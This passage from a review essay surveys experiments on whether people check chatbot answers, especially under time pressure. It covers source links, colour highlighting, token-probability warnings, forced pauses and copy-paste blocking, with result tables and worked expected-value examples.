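Searches of research databases and the web found no study that varied time pressure or stress, planted errors in a chatbot's text, and tracked whether those errors ended up in people's notes. Researchers could adapt the lecture experiment to do this by adding a few errors to the summaries, playing the lectures at two speeds, and recording which summaries people dragged into their notes and which errors they later corrected.

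As with the trip plans in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the fairest measure of checking would be the share of copied errors that students corrected, since hurried students might copy more errors just by copying more text. A test a week later, after students had studied their notes, could measure how many of the remaining errors they had learned.

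## What makes people check more, and whether it works under a deadline

Checking a hundred chatbot answers at two minutes each takes 200 minutes, and a reminder to be careful doesn't shorten that. A remedy is more likely to work if it changes a term in the checking rule. Rewards with feedback raise L, and they helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers, but the researchers didn't combine them with the 30-second limit. Designers add source links and clearer evidence to reduce t. Highlighting shows people which answers have a high p, so they can spend their time on those. A forced pause makes people think before they accept an answer.

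### Source links and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (they don't). Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictional chatbot, Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers included an explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, both, or neither.

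| Shown with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Minutes when right | Minutes when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Explanations led people to follow more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources reduced how often people followed wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Sources also added about 11 seconds to a question when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong.

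People opened a source for only about 26% of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, so people usually answered wrong even after opening a source. Part of the gap may reflect who opened sources and on which questions, because people chose when to open them.

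Opening a source was associated with spending about one extra minute per question. If such a check catches 37% of errors, which is probably too high, it would save the history student an expected 0.05 × 0.37 × 60 = 1.1 minutes. That is barely more than the minute it takes, so a slight rise in v would make the check no longer worthwhile. Kim and colleagues set no deadline, but a limit like Shaw and Nave's 30 seconds would leave no time for this kind of check.

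Removing explanations to prevent overreliance could do more harm than good. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would get 71% of questions right with sources alone, 75% with explanations alone and 77% with both. Kim and colleagues also warn that fake or broken links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Some explanations contradicted themselves, which made the error easy to catch without opening anything. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, not two-thirds. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so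 those questions may have differed in other ways.

### Quicker checks can miss more errors

*HoT* (2025) tested a way to make answers faster to check. An LLM marks the key facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them, so that a reader can match the two by colour. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to maths and reading questions were right, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

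Students who saw the highlights took an average of 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 seconds for those who saw the same answers without them. They accepted more of the right answers (84% versus 79%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55% versus 72%). The highlights seem to have made answers look better supported than they were.

In the checking rule, the time spent checking (t) and the chance of catching an error (d) both fell by about a quarter, so students caught about as many errors per minute of checking as before. The highlights would still raise the share of correct judgements if fewer than about a quarter of answers were wrong, because students would gain more on the right answers than they lost on the wrong ones. That gain matters less if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show whether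 the highlights would help more, or do more harm, if students had less time.

### Evidence for each claim

A source link can lead to a long document with no indication of where to look. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that divides a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each with claims and evidence in the source papers. It shows which of the answer's claims have no support. It also lists relevant claims that the answer leaves out, which ordinary citations can't do.

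The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft synthesized the papers, and the other defended one of them against critics. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, where clicking on a sentence showed the matching passage in a paper.

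| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the LLM significantly less with PaperTrail but kept just as much of its text. They also found PaperTrail significantly harder to use.

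More than half of the participants said lack of time made it harder to use the evidence or check claims. The researchers had advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and the four papers were 11 to 16 pages long. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The system's slow responses also used up some of that time.

This is a serious problem for any remedy that gives people more to read. PaperTrail may make each claim quicker to check, but it also gives people many more claims to check. They could work through them in an afternoon, but in 20 minutes they may learn only that the draft is less reliable than it looked. However, the advice to take 20 minutes applied to both interfaces, so the comments about time are participants' own explanations, not a measured effect of a deadline.

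The similarity score is also a poor measure of checking. One participant asked the chatbot questions to verify its claims and then left the draft unchanged, which counts as complete reliance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't plant errors or assess the quality of the final texts, so PaperTrail may have helped people remove a few important mistakes without changing the score much.

### Highlighting the numbers most likely to be wrong

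Highlighting can also direct people to the parts of an answer that most need checking. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, after a first experiment showed how rarely people noticed an LLM's mistakes. In that experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5 to decide which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length.

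The LLM tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On four easy comparisons, its users were about as accurate as people using the search engine. On the fifth, the LLM often gave the wrong cargo space for a Toyota 4Runner, and 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using the search engine. All 27 people who received a wrong answer from the LLM followed it without searching again to check it.

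The second experiment used GPT-3 and 120 new participants, who each made three comparisons. One group saw plain answers, another saw doubtful measurements highlighted in red, and a third also saw the rest highlighted in green. On the final comparison, where the LLM tended to make a mistake, 26% of people chose correctly with plain answers, 53% with red highlighting alone and 58% with both colours. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons was similar in all three groups, so the colours didn't noticeably discourage people from accepting right answers.

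People with highlighting did better largely because they searched again when they saw something highlighted in red. Among those who began by asking the LLM to make the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting ran a useful follow-up search on the final task, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On the previous task, where the LLM was usually right, only 5 of 24 people with highlighting ran one. The extra searches took some time, and nobody had a deadline.

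The colours came from the probabilities that an LLM calculates for each possible next token, or small piece of text, as it writes. If the token for "47" in "47.2 cubic feet" had a probability of 50% or less, the number appeared in red. Above 50%, it was green or had no colour, depending on the group.

This probability measures how likely the model was to produce the number, not whether the number is true. Many texts mention 1807 and abolition together, so a model might give 1807 a high probability in answer to the history student's question. The wrong date would then appear in green, giving the student even less reason to check it. A correct but unusual number could appear in red and waste the student's time. Spatharioti and colleagues warn that token probabilities don't reliably match accuracy, and that training a model on people's preferences can make the mismatch worse.

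Their experiment avoided this problem by giving the LLM the correct measurements in advance for everything except the first search in the final task. Its mistakes therefore tended to appear in red, and anyone who searched again was using a model that now had the correct measurements. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake. The experiment shows that people respond to a good warning, but it didn't test how often a chatbot could give one.

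If the warnings are good, they could help most under a deadline. Suppose 5 of the history student's 100 answers are wrong, and a tool flags 4 of those 5 along with 10 of the 95 right ones. Among the 14 flagged answers, the chance of an error is 4 in 14, so checking one saves an expected:

4/14 × 0.8 × 60 = 13.7 minutes

The check takes two minutes, so it stays worthwhile even if a deadline makes each minute worth six times as much. Checking only the 14 flagged answers takes 28 minutes, instead of 200 for all 100. Checking one of the other 86 saves only about 0.6 minutes on average, so the student can reasonably skip them and accept that one error will get through. If the tool flagged answers at random, a flagged answer would still have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the flags would be useless.

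How people respond to warnings also depends on the task. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain text and an answer that was only implied, on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. In the estimation task, fewer people adopted the AI's number outright when they saw the disclaimer or the highlighting. According to the paper, a remedy that works on one task may not work on another.

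### Forced pauses

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "time-outs" to interrupt hasty decisions. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. With AI, a forcing function might make people wait for the answer, explain why it could be wrong or give their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier research in which asking people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced overreliance. But people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome, so they might turn them off if they could.

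Asking people to answer first is the pause with the best evidence under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, hurried people overrelied less when they answered before seeing the AI's advice, though each question took them longer. This pause works best when people can answer quickly. The history student can guess a date in a few seconds, but answering an essay question first would mean writing the whole essay.

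A search for 2026 trials that both varied time pressure and tested a remedy found only the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues. Some participants had to work without the chatbot for the first two-thirds of their time. Those who had 10 minutes in total did badly, and 38% of them said they made little or no use of the chatbot once it became available.

With 30 minutes, participants who worked alone before getting a chatbot wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had one, a benefit that the overall essay scores don't show. Their average gap between the number of arguments for and against the proposal was 3.42, compared with 4.41 for people without a chatbot. Eight of those who worked alone first had initially argued only against the proposal, then added points in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's answers.

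Having a chatbot from the start may also discourage people from consulting sources. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for those without it. People may open documents for reasons other than checking the chatbot, though. Zhi and colleagues also planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether a forced delay helps people catch them.

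An extra step before the answer can make people check less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to judge a chatbot's advice on everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock needed within one week. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the chatbot about their preferences.

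| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted right answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Opened a source | 46% of answers | 37% of answers |

All these differences were significant except the one for opening sources. People who had answered the chatbot's questions felt it understood them better, which may have made checking seem less necessary. Of these people, 60% accepted an answer when the mistake was in a part of the decision the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere.

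Acceptance may have increased partly because the questions let the chatbot match its advice to people's preferences, whereas the other group received options chosen at random and had more reason to ask for changes. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph containing the mistake, the rise in acceptance, from 57% to 66%, was not significant.

The mistakes were also easier to notice than many factual errors, because people could compare the answer with a list of requirements beside it. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the linked source. There was no deadline, and everyone had to wait at least 20 seconds before moving on, but the wait didn't make everyone check carefully.

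### Blocking copy and paste

Kreijkes and colleagues suggest blocking copy and paste to stop pupils copying chatbot text into their notes, but they didn't test it. Copy and paste was accidentally blocked in Lehmann and colleagues' first programming experiment, but the chatbot's solutions were usually right, so we can't tell from that experiment whether blocking helps people catch errors.

The essay experiment suggests that a block on pasting might affect only a small share of writers. Zhi and colleagues logged pasting and found that 28 of the 290 people with a chatbot (about 10%) pasted its text into their essays. But 223 of the 290 (77%) wrote sentences that overlapped with the chatbot's. Some of this overlap probably arose because the participants and the chatbot used the same documents. The rest could have come from retyping or paraphrasing, which a block wouldn't prevent.

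Hurried people in that experiment were less likely to paste. Of the 139 people with 10 minutes, 8 did so, compared with 20 of the 151 with 30 minutes. But those who pasted in a hurry copied more of their essays. Among people who had the chatbot throughout, pasted text made up an average of 58% of the essay for the three who pasted with 10 minutes and 20% for the six who pasted with 30. With so few people, this is weak evidence that a block would matter more under a deadline.

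Blocking paste makes a chatbot's text harder to use without making it easier to check. Retyping a 100-word paragraph at 40 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, longer than the history student needs to look up a date. Reading each word while typing might help the student notice a sentence that makes no sense. But typing 1807 by hand doesn't make it look any less plausible, and under a deadline, the time spent typing leaves less time to check the encyclopedia. Blocking paste also barely slows someone who needs only the date, which takes a second to retype.

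Blocking pasting could reduce errors in notes because people would copy less text, even if they checked no more of it. It could also stop them from pasting useful material, such as a textbook quotation or a link to check later. It might be better to let students paste text into their notes but label it as unchecked until they open a source. The label would take no time during a lecture, and weeks later the student could see which dates still needed checking. Researchers would need to test whether students acted on these labels or learned to ignore them.
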